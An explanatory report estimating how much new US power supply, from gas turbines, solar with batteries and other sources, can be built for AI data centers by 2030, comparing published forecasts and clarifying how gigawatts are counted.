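# How much new US power supply can be built for AI data centers by 2030

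## How gigawatts are counted, and estimates based on demand forecasts

AI data centers house the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and they use electricity on the scale of heavy industry. A large aluminum smelter draws up to about 1 gigawatt (GW), and developers now plan single data center campuses of 1 to 5 GW. More computing takes more power, so electricity supply is one of the limits on how fast AI can grow in the United States. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI compared four possible limits (power, chip manufacturing, training data and the unavoidable delays inside a computation) and concluded that power would probably limit growth first.

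Published figures for how much new power supply can reach US AI data centers by the end of 2030 range from about 30 GW to more than 150 GW. Part of that spread comes from real disagreement about what utilities and manufacturers can build. Much of it comes from differences in units, and from sources treating forecasts of data center demand as estimates of what can be supplied.

### Four kinds of gigawatt

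A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which energy flows, like liters per second for water. Analysts count the energy used over a year in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady 1 GW adds up to 8.76 TWh. A data center's *average load* in gigawatts is its yearly energy use in TWh divided by 8.76.

Power plants are measured differently, by their *nameplate capacity*, which is the most a plant can produce under rated conditions. No fleet produces that much all year. According to Epoch AI, US plants had about 1,200 GW of nameplate capacity and produced 477 GW on average in 2023. Average output is lower because solar and wind plants don't always have sun or wind, plants need repairs, and some plants are needed only on the hottest afternoons.

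*Accredited capacity* is the part of a plant's nameplate capacity that grid planners count on in the few hours when power might run short. Where the worst hour falls on a dark winter evening, planners credit a solar farm with very little of its nameplate capacity and a gas plant with most of it.

Data center size is usually given as *IT capacity*, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Engineers calculate the power for the whole building by multiplying IT capacity by a ratio called power usage effectiveness, which Epoch AI put at about 1.2 for AI data centers and 1.5 for others. Developers often request a grid connection larger than this total to allow a margin for maintenance and failures.

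A campus with 1 GW of IT capacity might need 1.2 GW once cooling is included. If it runs at half of that over the year, its average load is 0.6 GW. To match this energy with solar farms that average a quarter of their rating, a company would have to build 2.4 GW of nameplate capacity. The same campus could therefore be described as a 0.6, 1, 1.2 or 2.4 GW project, depending on which measure is used.

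### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, publishes a standard count of data center electricity use. In December 2024 it estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is a load of about 20 GW in 2023 and 37 to 66 GW in 2028.

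Converting average load into data center capacity also requires assuming a utilization rate, the share of its capacity that a data center uses on average. At 50%, the 2028 figures become 74 to 132 GW. The same forecast can therefore be correctly reported as 37 GW, the low end of average load, or as 132 GW, the high end of capacity. Specialists also confuse these measures. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch AI, lists the Berkeley forecast as both 74 to 132 GW and 45 to 90 GW of installed capacity in the same table row. The lower range matches the forecast only if data centers run at roughly three-quarters of capacity or more.

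*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) updates the laboratory's earlier count. It puts data center use at 192 TWh in 2024, or 22 GW of average load. Its central forecast is 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the old range, and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of US electricity. The 2030 forecast equals 74 GW of average load, or 148 GW of grid connections at 50% utilization. It could be as low as 521 TWh or as high as 843 TWh if every uncertainty pushed it in the same direction.

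The researchers estimate electricity use from the bottom up. They take forecasts of chip shipments, assume a lifetime for each machine (five years for AI servers), and multiply the number in service by the power each one draws. The result depends heavily on how hard the servers work. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030, AI servers answering users' requests will do 20% of the computing they could, because operators size them for the busiest moments, and that an idle server still draws 20% of its rated power. As a simplified illustration, if a busy server drew its full rating, the average would be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36% of the rating. If both assumptions were 30%, the average would be 51%. In the full model, that change raises the 2030 total to 782 TWh without adding servers, so the 148 GW of connections would still be enough. Energy use can change without a change in capacity, which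 is one reason to be careful when converting between them.

AI servers account for 55% of the forecast 649 TWh, an average load of about 41 GW. Adding cooling at the ratio Smith and colleagues expect for AI facilities raises this to 46 GW.

All of this measures demand. The model starts from chip orders and assumes that every chip can be powered, with no limit on grid power. For lack of better data, it also counts every custom AI chip shipped worldwide as if it went to the United States, which probably inflates the result.

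### Reading supply off growth forecasts

In 2024, Epoch AI used numbers like these to produce the best-known estimate of the power available for AI. The group wanted to know whether training runs, the long computations that produce a model, could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030.

Epoch first estimated the capacity of existing US data centers, which consumed a little over 20 GW on average. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, had said that its data centers used 60% of their capacity, and experts Epoch consulted said 40 to 50%. These rates implied a total capacity of 33 to 50 GW, and Epoch chose 40 GW. As a check, it cited SemiAnalysis, which had counted about 36 GW of IT capacity in North America at the end of 2023. But that figure covers only the computers, which need 43 to 54 GW with cooling included, so it is a weaker check than it appears.

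Data center capacity grew about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023. For future annual growth, Dominion planned for 10 to 15%, another Virginia utility expected 17%, and Goldman Sachs forecast 15%. Epoch judged 10 to 30% achievable and took 15% as its central rate. At 15%, 40 GW would grow over six years to roughly 90 GW in 2030. The total depends mostly on the growth rate chosen, and would be 71 GW at 10% and 193 GW at 30%.

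The capacity available for AI is the total minus what non-AI data centers need. These had about 37 GW in 2024, and at 8% growth a year they would need about 60 GW by 2030. That leaves 30 GW for AI, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. This figure is also sensitive to the assumed growth rate. The forecasts of non-AI growth that Epoch gathered ranged from 8% to 11%, and at 11% AI would have only about 21 GW. Epoch noted that AI could easily get more than estimated, since cloud companies might shift capacity to AI if it paid better.

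To estimate the power available for a single training run, Epoch guessed that the largest company would hold a third of AI capacity and could devote 80% of its share to one run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW spread over many sites, with a range of 2 to 45 GW after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, used 27 megawatts. A 2030 run that followed the trend would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected better chips, simpler number formats and longer runs to make it 24 times more power-efficient. It would therefore need about 6 GW, so the estimated 8 GW would be just about enough.

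This derivation doesn't count power plants. Epoch used projections of how much data centers *would* grow as evidence of how much they *could* grow, and said this made the result arguably conservative. That is reasonable up to a point, because utilities that plan for 15% growth presumably think they can deliver it, and they might deliver more if customers asked. But a utility can also misjudge what its own suppliers can deliver, so the estimate is best read as a demand forecast used as a somewhat uncertain lower bound on supply.

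### The cost of power relative to chips

Epoch AI estimated what AI companies would pay to power an H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, by building new gas plants. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1,700 watts, including its share of supporting equipment and cooling. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions. Epoch put the plant's construction at $1,500 to $4,000 per chip and its running costs at about $2,000. At the top of that range, power adds $6,000, or 20%, to the cost of a $30,000 chip.

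Epoch expected the share to rise because computing per dollar was doubling every two years, while computing per watt was doubling every three. Over six years, a dollar would buy eight times as much computing and each unit of computing would need a quarter of the power, so each dollar spent on chips would add twice as much electricity demand. This would double the share from 20% to 40% by 2030.

The 40% figure is high partly because it assumes the expensive plant with carbon capture. With the $1,500 plant, the same calculation gives about 12% in 2024 and 23% in 2030. The trend is also in some doubt, because a year later EPRI, again working with Epoch, assumed that the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates and that power per dollar stays flat. In any of these cases, a company that can afford the chips can afford the power plant.

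In December 2025 four Epoch researchers published a newsletter titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists with the subtitle "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives the group's position as of July 2026 that on current trends US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade, and that supply will "probably" keep up. Ostrovsky argues that US generation has stayed flat for decades because demand was flat too. The main example of how quickly power can be added is xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

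The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws nearly the opposite lesson from xAI. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, it cites the company's rented mobile generators in Memphis as evidence of how long the wait for grid power had become. Data centers in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for power, and the largest cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own.

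The two sides agree that buyers will pay almost anything, but they disagree about whether paying more gets power built sooner. The cost argument can't settle this because it assumes that builders can keep adding power at today's price. Epoch AI itself warned in 2024 that transmission lines took about ten years, grid connections had recently averaged five, transformers could take two, and anything beyond roughly 100 GW would require unprecedented effort. Reaching 100 GW in units of 140 megawatts would mean repeating what xAI did about 700 times, with all the builders competing for the same turbines.

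### Newer forecasts, and the capacity already running

EPRI and Epoch AI made a fresh estimate in August 2025, this time for AI directly. They put worldwide AI capacity at 10 GW and assigned half of it to the United States. From that 5 GW they projected more than 50 GW by 2030, counting the peak power of the whole facility. They reached the number by several routes, all of which assume that the US keeps its half:

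- Extending the recent growth in installed chips, adjusted for efficiency, gives 64% a year and 60 GW.
- Growth in chip production of 70% a year, an aggressive case, gives 70 GW.
- If the largest cloud companies keep raising their investment by 40% a year, the result is 50 GW.
- If that investment grows by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, the result is 30 GW.

These estimates measure demand, or at most chip supply, and EPRI says it is unclear whether the power sector can meet them.

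EPRI published national scenarios for all data centers in May 2024, before most of the investment boom. In the highest scenario, demand grew 15% a year and reached 9.1% of US electricity by 2030. Smith and colleagues report that EPRI's 2026 update ranges from roughly 390 to 800 TWh. The low end is about the 400 TWh that demand would have reached on Goldman Sachs's 15% growth path, so the update's slowest case roughly matches the fast growth forecast in 2024.

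The largest estimate in circulation comes from the consultancy McKinsey. Its *Powering AI*, which draws on events up to early 2026, estimates that the US power sector could add more than 150 GW of capacity for data centers by 2030 even if demand is low. This estimate is also derived from a demand forecast. McKinsey's model projects that the computers in all US data centers will draw 121 GW in 2030. About 84 GW of that is new, and cooling and other overheads bring the new load to about 120 GW. The added capacity presumably exceeds the new load because a power system needs spare capacity.

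The table makes the 2030 forecasts comparable where the sources allow it. It applies EPRI's 70% utilization to AI capacity and treats Ostrovsky's 100 GW as capacity, which is how Epoch usually reports data centers.

| Forecast | Covers | Figure for 2030 | Average load | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | AI | 30 GW of capacity | 21 GW | Demand forecasts, used as a floor for supply |
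| EPRI, August 2025 | AI | Over 50 GW of capacity | Over 35 GW | Demand |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | AI | 55% of 649 TWh, plus cooling | 46 GW | Demand |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | AI | 100 GW of capacity | 70 GW | Demand |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | All data centers | 649 TWh | 74 GW | Demand |
| EPRI, 2026 update | All data centers | 390–800 TWh | 45–91 GW | Demand |
| McKinsey, 2026 | All data centers | 121 GW of IT demand | Not given | Demand |

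Each of the four AI forecasts is higher than the one before it. Their methods differ, so they don't form a consistent series, but longer-range forecasts from a single firm also rose. In December 2025, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecast that US data centers would need 106 GW in 2035. By July 2026 its forecast was 194 GW, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). A supply estimate that takes its growth rate from demand forecasts would have nearly doubled in those seven months, even though the ability to build power plants had not.

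Installed capacity has also grown faster than the older forecasts projected. Epoch AI put AI data centers worldwide at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. There is no equally direct count for the United States, but EPRI gathered evidence that the US accounts for 45% of all data center energy use and 75% of the computing power in known large AI clusters. Applied to the worldwide total, those shares imply roughly 14 to 22 GW in the US at the end of 2025, which is already about half to three-quarters of what Epoch had projected for 2030 (30 GW). EPRI's starting point of 5 GW also looks out of date, partly because it was based on data from 2024 and the very start of 2025.

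Most forecasts give a total for 2030, so finding the new supply means subtracting the installed base. If 14 to 22 GW was running at the end of 2025, a total of 50 GW leaves about 28 to 36 GW to add, and a total of 100 GW leaves 78 to 86 GW.

Of these forecasts, only McKinsey's compares demand with supply, using a rough national tally. Existing plants have about 40 GW of headroom that operators can call on when needed, and companies have committed to build about 100 GW more. But 50 to 75 GW of old coal and gas plants are likely to retire, and data centers add 120 GW of load. That leaves a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW by 2030.

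Even if too few new plants are built, some of those data centers could still get power from existing ones. In the high-demand scenario of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), supply chain bottlenecks and slow permitting keep most new generation from arriving by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants run for more hours instead. This provides more energy over a year but helps much less in the hours when those plants are already at full output, so new capacity is still needed for those hours.

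## Gas turbines: from order books to working US plants

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan. Their factories now limit how many US gas plants can open by 2030, so part of the supply can be estimated by counting turbines, without forecasting demand.

### From a reservation to first power

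A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot stream to turn a generator. A *simple-cycle* plant releases the exhaust and converts roughly 35 to 42% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A *combined-cycle* plant uses the exhaust heat to run a steam turbine, which adds about 50% more power and raises efficiency to around 60%. *Aeroderivative* turbines are adapted jet engines. Most produce 20 to 60 megawatts, compared with more than 400 for the largest conventional machines. However, aeroderivative turbines start in about ten minutes, and crews can install them quickly.

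A buyer usually begins by paying for a slot reservation, which holds a place in the maker's production schedule. Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average (S&P Global, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026). In August 2026, the wait from order to delivery was three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026). It may already be longer, since a turbine ordered from Siemens Energy in November 2026 would arrive in 2030 or 2031, according to Jendrischik's *Siemens und Siemens Energy* (2026).

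Buyers can obtain permits and prepare the site while they wait for a turbine. After delivery, a simple-cycle plant typically takes another 6 to 12 months to start producing power. A combined-cycle plant takes 18 to 24 months because it also has a boiler, a steam turbine and a cooling system. Its gas turbine must therefore arrive by about the middle of 2029 for the plant to run by December 2030. A developer who starts looking for a large turbine now is probably too late for 2030, unless another buyer gives up a slot or a smaller maker has one free.

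### What the makers have sold and what they can build

GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Firm orders accounted for 53 GW and slot reservations for 63 GW. The total was 50 GW in May 2025, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025), and 83 GW at the end of that year, according to GE Vernova. The company signed another 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026 and expected at least 130 GW under contract by year-end, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

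Output is growing much more slowly. GE Vernova planned to reach a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, then 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year. Shipments vary from quarter to quarter, and the company had already installed about 325 new machines in its factories, so the 20 GW target is plausible. The 30 GW target is less certain. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) cites a BNP Paribas analyst who thinks it depends on customers firming up future orders. Either way, most turbines built in 2030 would come too late to produce power that year.

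Siemens Energy had firm orders for 69 GW at the end of June 2026, more than GE Vernova's 53 GW on the same basis. Including reservations, it expected a total of 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. From April to June it booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW, and it expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW over the financial year ending in September. Annual profit rose from €1.7 billion to €4.1 billion, according to its November 2026 results. Jendrischik reports that the company's factories will produce more each year until 2030, but that it has no quick way to increase output further.

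Mitsubishi's backlog in August 2026 was 32 or 35 GW (Jaffe gives both figures). The company plans to double its 2024 production capacity, although its finance chief said this did not mean immediately seeking twice as many orders. By early November, Doosan Enerbility, a newer supplier from South Korea, had overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline.

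### Why a backlog overstates supply

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together have more than 200 GW under contract worldwide. Only part of this will be available to US data centers by 2030, even though the total looks large enough to meet any forecast of their demand. GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers are in 25 countries, and only 20% of them are data center operators. Many of the turbines will also arrive too late to supply power by 2030. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was taking reservations for 2031 by July 2026. It had already committed more than half of that year's production.

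Some turbines will replace old plants and add little or nothing to total capacity. Siemens Energy expects a base market of 70 to 80 GW a year, excluding most data center demand, partly because countries are switching from coal to gas.

More than half of GE Vernova's total consists of reservations, which buyers can abandon. While demand exceeds supply, another customer would probably take any abandoned slot, so the factory would still build the turbine.

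Annual output is a better starting point. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world's factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year, while orders run at about 110 GW, according to Jendrischik. wallstreetONLINE's *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026) reported orders of 38 GW in a single recent quarter, a rate of 152 GW a year. Siemens Energy forecasts a market of 110 to 120 GW a year, which S&P Global describes as annual additions. Factories would have to expand by more than half to supply that much, so the forecast makes more sense as a measure of orders.

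### From world output to US data centers

The table estimates how much US gas capacity could start running by the end of 2030, using turbines delivered from January 2026 onward. It leaves out turbines delivered earlier but not yet installed, which would add a little capacity.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output in 2026 (assumed) | 60 GW | 65 GW | 70 GW |
| Growth in output (assumed) | None | GE Vernova's planned rate | GE Vernova's planned rate |
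| Last delivery in time for 2030 (assumed) | End of 2028 | Mid-2029 | End of 2029 |
| Total deliveries | 180 GW | 258 GW | 326 GW |
| US share (assumed) | 25% | One-third | 40% |
| New US gas capacity | 45 GW | 86 GW | 130 GW |
| Data center share (assumed) | One-third | 45% | 60% |
| New gas capacity for data centers | 15 GW | 39 GW | 78 GW |

If GE Vernova's output rises in even steps between its targets, it will be 10% above the 2026 level in 2027, 20% above in 2028 and 35% above in 2029. The high case applies those increases to the whole industry, starting from 70 GW in 2026: 70 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.35) = 326 GW. The middle case starts from 65 GW and counts only half of 2029's output. The low case assumes 60 GW a year for three years.

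There is little evidence on the US share of gas turbine orders. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* counts more than $55 billion of projects involving GE Vernova, of which more than $15 billion (about 27%) are in the United States and Canada. Four of the ten large turbines that Mitsubishi sold in one quarter of 2026 went to US buyers. The highest figure is about 60%, for Siemens Energy's 14 GW of orders in its 2025 financial year up to June. Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn* could mean that this share went to the United States as a whole or to US data centers alone.

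The data center share is harder to estimate because turbine makers report it for the whole world. Siemens Energy aims to keep data centers at about a quarter of its gas turbine business, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s*. If most of those data centers are in the United States, data centers must take much more than a quarter of US deliveries. US data centers receive 15% of world deliveries in the middle case (one-third × 45%) and 24% in the high case.

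Older orders support the middle case. In May 2025, only about a third of GE Vernova's 21 GW of reservations, or 7 GW, were linked to data centers. That was 14% of everything then under contract, not counting any data centers among the firm orders. Much of the turbine capacity delivered through 2028 will come from contracts of that period. By spring 2026, data center developers were placing most of Siemens Energy's new turbine orders, according to a company sales executive cited by Jendrischik, but many of those turbines won't arrive until 2029 or later. However, these figures may count turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers as utility orders, which would make the data center share too low.

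It is also unclear whether the makers' gigawatts include steam turbines, because reports refer only to "gas turbines" or "gas equipment". The table assumes that the figures cover the whole plant. If they cover only gas turbines, a combined-cycle plant would have about 1.5 times the capacity shown. The low case allows two years for installation, which suits combined-cycle plants, so its data center figure could rise from 15 GW to about 22 GW. The high case would gain less because turbines that arrive in late 2029 could run only as simple-cycle plants by the end of 2030.

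All three cases are clearly possible to build if the turbines arrive, because they are consistent with what US builders have done before. The cases average 9, 17 and 26 GW a year from 2026 to 2030, and the country added about 250 GW of gas capacity from 2000 to 2010, an average of 25 GW a year. But that boom outran demand. Several power developers went bankrupt and turbine makers had idle factories for years, which helps explain why the makers are expanding cautiously even with record orders. In November 2026, Siemens Energy announced plans to buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

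Data centers can't use all of this capacity at once. A campus that depends on its own plant needs spare turbines to cover repairs and breakdowns. If a quarter of the capacity is spare, the middle case's 39 GW can support about 29 GW of load. If AI got all of it, that would meet the low end of the 28 to 36 GW of growth needed to reach 50 GW of US AI capacity in 2030. Reaching 100 GW would take 78 to 86 GW of growth, more than even the high case could support after setting aside spare turbines.

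### Prices, pipelines, workers and permits

GE Vernova expects its average turbine price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% above the 2025 level, according to ServerNews. If the turbine accounts for a quarter of a plant's cost, a 50% increase makes the whole plant about 12% more expensive. The cost of a new gas plant had already risen from $785 per kilowatt in 2022 to $2,400 in 2025, according to the head of NextEra Energy, a large US power company. An ordinary plant therefore costs about what Epoch AI had assumed for one with carbon capture, which puts the cost of power, as a share of chip costs, near the top of Epoch's estimated range.

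AI companies can pay these prices, and some pay extra for early delivery. A Siemens Energy executive told investors in June that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency." Paying more gets power built sooner for a buyer who obtains an earlier slot, but total supply grows only as the factories expand. Until then, US data centers can take turbines that would have gone elsewhere. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that demand from data centers and the United States had led many other customers to postpone their decisions. Over time, this could push the US share toward the high case.

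Pipeline capacity limits new gas plants more than the supply of gas does. A combined-cycle plant producing 1 GW around the clock burns about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, and a simple-cycle plant with the same output burns about 230 million. Supplying 29 GW would take 4 to 7 billion cubic feet a day, or roughly 4 to 6% of US production. But a new interstate pipeline needs federal approval and often takes three to five years, so a plant is much more likely to open by 2030 if it is next to an existing pipeline with spare capacity.

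Gas plant developers also compete with builders of gas export terminals and data centers for welders, pipefitters and electricians. Large plants need an air permit before construction can begin, and getting one commonly takes a year or more. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, so regulators may require additional pollution controls. Plants that sell power to the grid must also wait for a connection.

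### Smaller machines at the data center

On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, and smaller machines can shorten the wait for turbines. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova sold 61 aeroderivative turbines and 52 heavy-duty units. The September press release *Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand* announced a larger purchase, totaling 119 small turbines. Dynamis will build them into mobile units with a total capacity of more than 1.7 GW, or about 14 MW per turbine. The industry's output probably already includes these machines, so adding them to the table could count them twice.

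Piston engines and fuel cells are sources of supply separate from turbines. Gas-burning piston engines produce roughly 2 to 20 megawatts each, so a large campus may need hundreds of them. They are more efficient than most small turbines, and one breakdown removes little power. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity chemically, without burning it, and emit very little nitrogen oxide. In 2025 Bloom Energy, a leading US maker, announced plans to double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Four years at that rate would provide 8 GW if every unit went to a US data center.

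The best-known example of rapid on-site generation is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI brought online in 122 days in 2024. It started on mobile gas generators and later received a 150-megawatt grid supply. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines at the site, totaling about 420 megawatts. None had an air permit. The operators relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which opponents said did not apply. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts.

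For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI placed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and applied to run 41 of them permanently. By early November 2026 the company, now part of Musk's SpaceX, faced a possible $6.1 million fine over data center construction in Mississippi and new litigation over gas turbines, according to a headline on ServerNews.

A fine of that size is unlikely to deter an AI company. Epoch AI's 2024 figures are $30,000 and 1,700 watts per chip, so a 140-megawatt data center would hold about $2.5 billion of chips. If the chips last five years, they lose about $1.35 million in value each day, so the fine is less than the value lost in a five-day delay. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost the company far more.

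Even SpaceX is having trouble finding enough turbines. Musk plans for the company to make its own, according to *SpaceX-Energiehunger bewegt Tesla und Siemens Energy* (Voss, 2026). A new manufacturer would still need heat-resistant blades, which come from a few specialized foundries, and time to test its design, so it is unlikely to add much capacity before 2030.

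## Solar with batteries, and nuclear restarts

Solar farms and batteries need no turbines, and US developers already build them faster than any other source. In the 12 months to September 2026, they added 27.6 GW of solar and 18.2 GW of batteries but only 5.8 GW of gas, and nuclear capacity did not change. These figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, as reported in Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026).

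### Plans and what developers finish

The table's results and 2026 plans come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The newer solar forecasts come from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (November 2026), and the newer battery plans come from EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (August 2026).

| | Solar | Batteries |
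|---|---|---|
| Built in 2025 | 27.2 GW | 15 GW |
| Planned for 2026, as of February | 43.4 GW | 24 GW |
| Expected for 2026, latest figures | 31 GW | 22 GW |
| Expected for 2027 | 40 GW | 26 GW |
| Planned for 2028 | Not given | 14 GW |

The low battery figure for 2028 probably means that many developers haven't reported their plans yet.

Solar developers usually build less than they plan. In January 2024 they expected to add 36 GW that year but added 31 GW, according to EIA's *Fewer U.S. solar projects are reporting delays in their expected online date* (2025). In autumn 2025 they planned 32 GW for the following 12 months and built 27.6 GW. Both times they built about 86% of what they had planned.

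The shortfall in 2026 looks larger. Developers opened 11.5 GW of solar from January to June, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026* (2026). To meet February's plan, they would have had to open another 32 GW by the end of December, more than they have ever built in a full year. The November forecast of 31 GW for the full year is 71% of the plan.

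Most planned capacity that isn't built on schedule is built later. In the third quarter of 2025, projects with about 20% of planned solar capacity reported a delay. That was below EIA's December 2022 peak of 33% but double the 2020 level, according to Axios (2025). Delays just before opening typically last a month or two, and developers cancel less than 1% of planned capacity in a typical month. Cancellations of 1% a month would add up to 11% over a year.

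### The tax deadlines

The federal tax law of July 2025 gave solar developers a reason to finish by 2030. A solar project can still earn a federal tax credit, often worth 30% of its cost, if construction began by July 4, 2026. Treasury rules generally give developers until the end of the fourth calendar year after the year they started to finish, so a project begun in 2025 has until the end of 2029 and one begun in early 2026 has until the end of 2030. Projects begun later qualify only if they are running by the end of 2027.

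The law will therefore probably reduce solar construction more after 2030 than before. But from 2028 to 2030, most new solar will have to come from projects begun before the deadline, or from buyers willing to pay without the credit. Some of the early projects are still mostly plans, since a developer could qualify with a modest amount of physical work. The deadlines also led developers to postpone some projects due in late 2025 while they worked to qualify others for the credit, according to *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* from SEIA, the solar industry's trade association.

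Batteries keep their credit if construction begins by the end of 2033, but projects begun after 2025 face limits on Chinese components.

If developers meet the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and then build 30 to 40 GW of solar a year, they will add about 160 to 190 GW by the end of 2030. US solar farms generated an average of 23.2% of their nameplate capacity in 2024, according to EIA figures cited by SUN DAY (2026), a group that campaigns for renewable energy. At that rate, the new farms would produce an average of 37 to 44 GW. EIA does not report how much of this will serve data centers. If a third did, it would supply 12 to 15 GW of average load, but much of that energy would come around midday.

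### Supplying a constant gigawatt

A data center that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. Solar panels with a capacity factor of 25% average a quarter of their nameplate capacity, so 4 GW of panels produce 24 GWh on an average day. At the national capacity factor of 23.2%, the data center would need 4.3 GW of panels.

The panels can carry the whole load for perhaps 8 to 10 hours a day. Batteries must supply the other 14 to 16 hours, or 14 to 16 GWh. Around noon the panels produce close to 4 GW, so 1 GW runs the data center and up to 3 GW charges the batteries. Charging and discharging wastes 10 to 15% of the stored energy, and making up for that takes another 0.3 to 0.4 GW of panels.

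This system works only on an average day. Suppose clouds cut solar output to 30% of average for five days. The panels would then produce 7 GWh a day, 17 GWh less than the data center needs, and a full 16 GWh battery would run out in about a day. The shortfall over the five days would be 85 GWh, so covering it with batteries alone would take more than five times the storage. Generating enough power on the cloudy days instead would take 13 GW of panels in total, and most of their output would go to waste in good weather.

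Winter causes a longer shortage. If December output is 60% of the yearly average, the site needs 6.7 GW of panels to generate as much power as it uses that month, and it then has far too much in June. Batteries are too expensive to store summer power for winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) considers adding hydrogen storage, but most designs burn gas when solar output falls short because it is cheaper.

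Battery production is growing fast enough to matter at this scale. The United States had just over 200 GWh installed by the third quarter of 2026 and could have 708 GWh by 2030, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026). Carrying a gigawatt of constant load through an average night takes 15 GWh of storage, so the additional 500 GWh could carry about 33 GW. Wood Mackenzie's forecast is lower, at 655 GWh by 2031, according to Bonner's *US on track to double BESS capacity by 2028, EIA reports* (2026). That forecast implies that the average battery will run for only 3.3 hours at full power. Owners mostly build batteries to sell power in the evening, so data centers would have to order many of their own.

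### The off-grid microgrid study

In December 2024, researchers from the payments company Stripe, the software company Paces and the energy developer Scale Microgrids published a study of off-grid solar data centers. In their design, panels supply the computers and charge batteries, and on-site gas generators cover the remaining hours. They modeled thousands of equipment combinations and summarized the results in *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, published in North American Clean Energy.

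A system that got 44% of its energy from solar cost almost the same as one running only on gas. At 90% solar, electricity cost about $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas alone. For a data center drawing a constant 1 GW, the difference is about $200 million a year, small next to the roughly $18 billion of chips it would hold, based on Epoch AI's 2024 figures.

Other estimates are much higher. S&P Global (2026) estimated $130 per megawatt-hour for solar and batteries, before tax credits, and $61 for a combined-cycle gas plant in Texas. Its solar system has no gas backup, so it needs more equipment to cover the worst days. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* looked at sites across the continental United States, including cloudier regions. It found that connecting panels, batteries and computers on direct current saves 17%, or $70 per megawatt-hour, by removing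 inverters, which means an ordinary system would cost about $410. Solar microgrids look affordable mainly in sunny places and with some gas backup.

The researchers found enough suitable land in the Southwest for over 1,200 GW of data centers. At 5 to 7 acres per megawatt, 4 GW of panels cover 31 to 44 square miles, and a 90% solar system needs more. West Texas looked especially good because 95% of the land is privately owned, so projects need fewer government approvals. Developers would still have to find sites near gas pipelines and roads.

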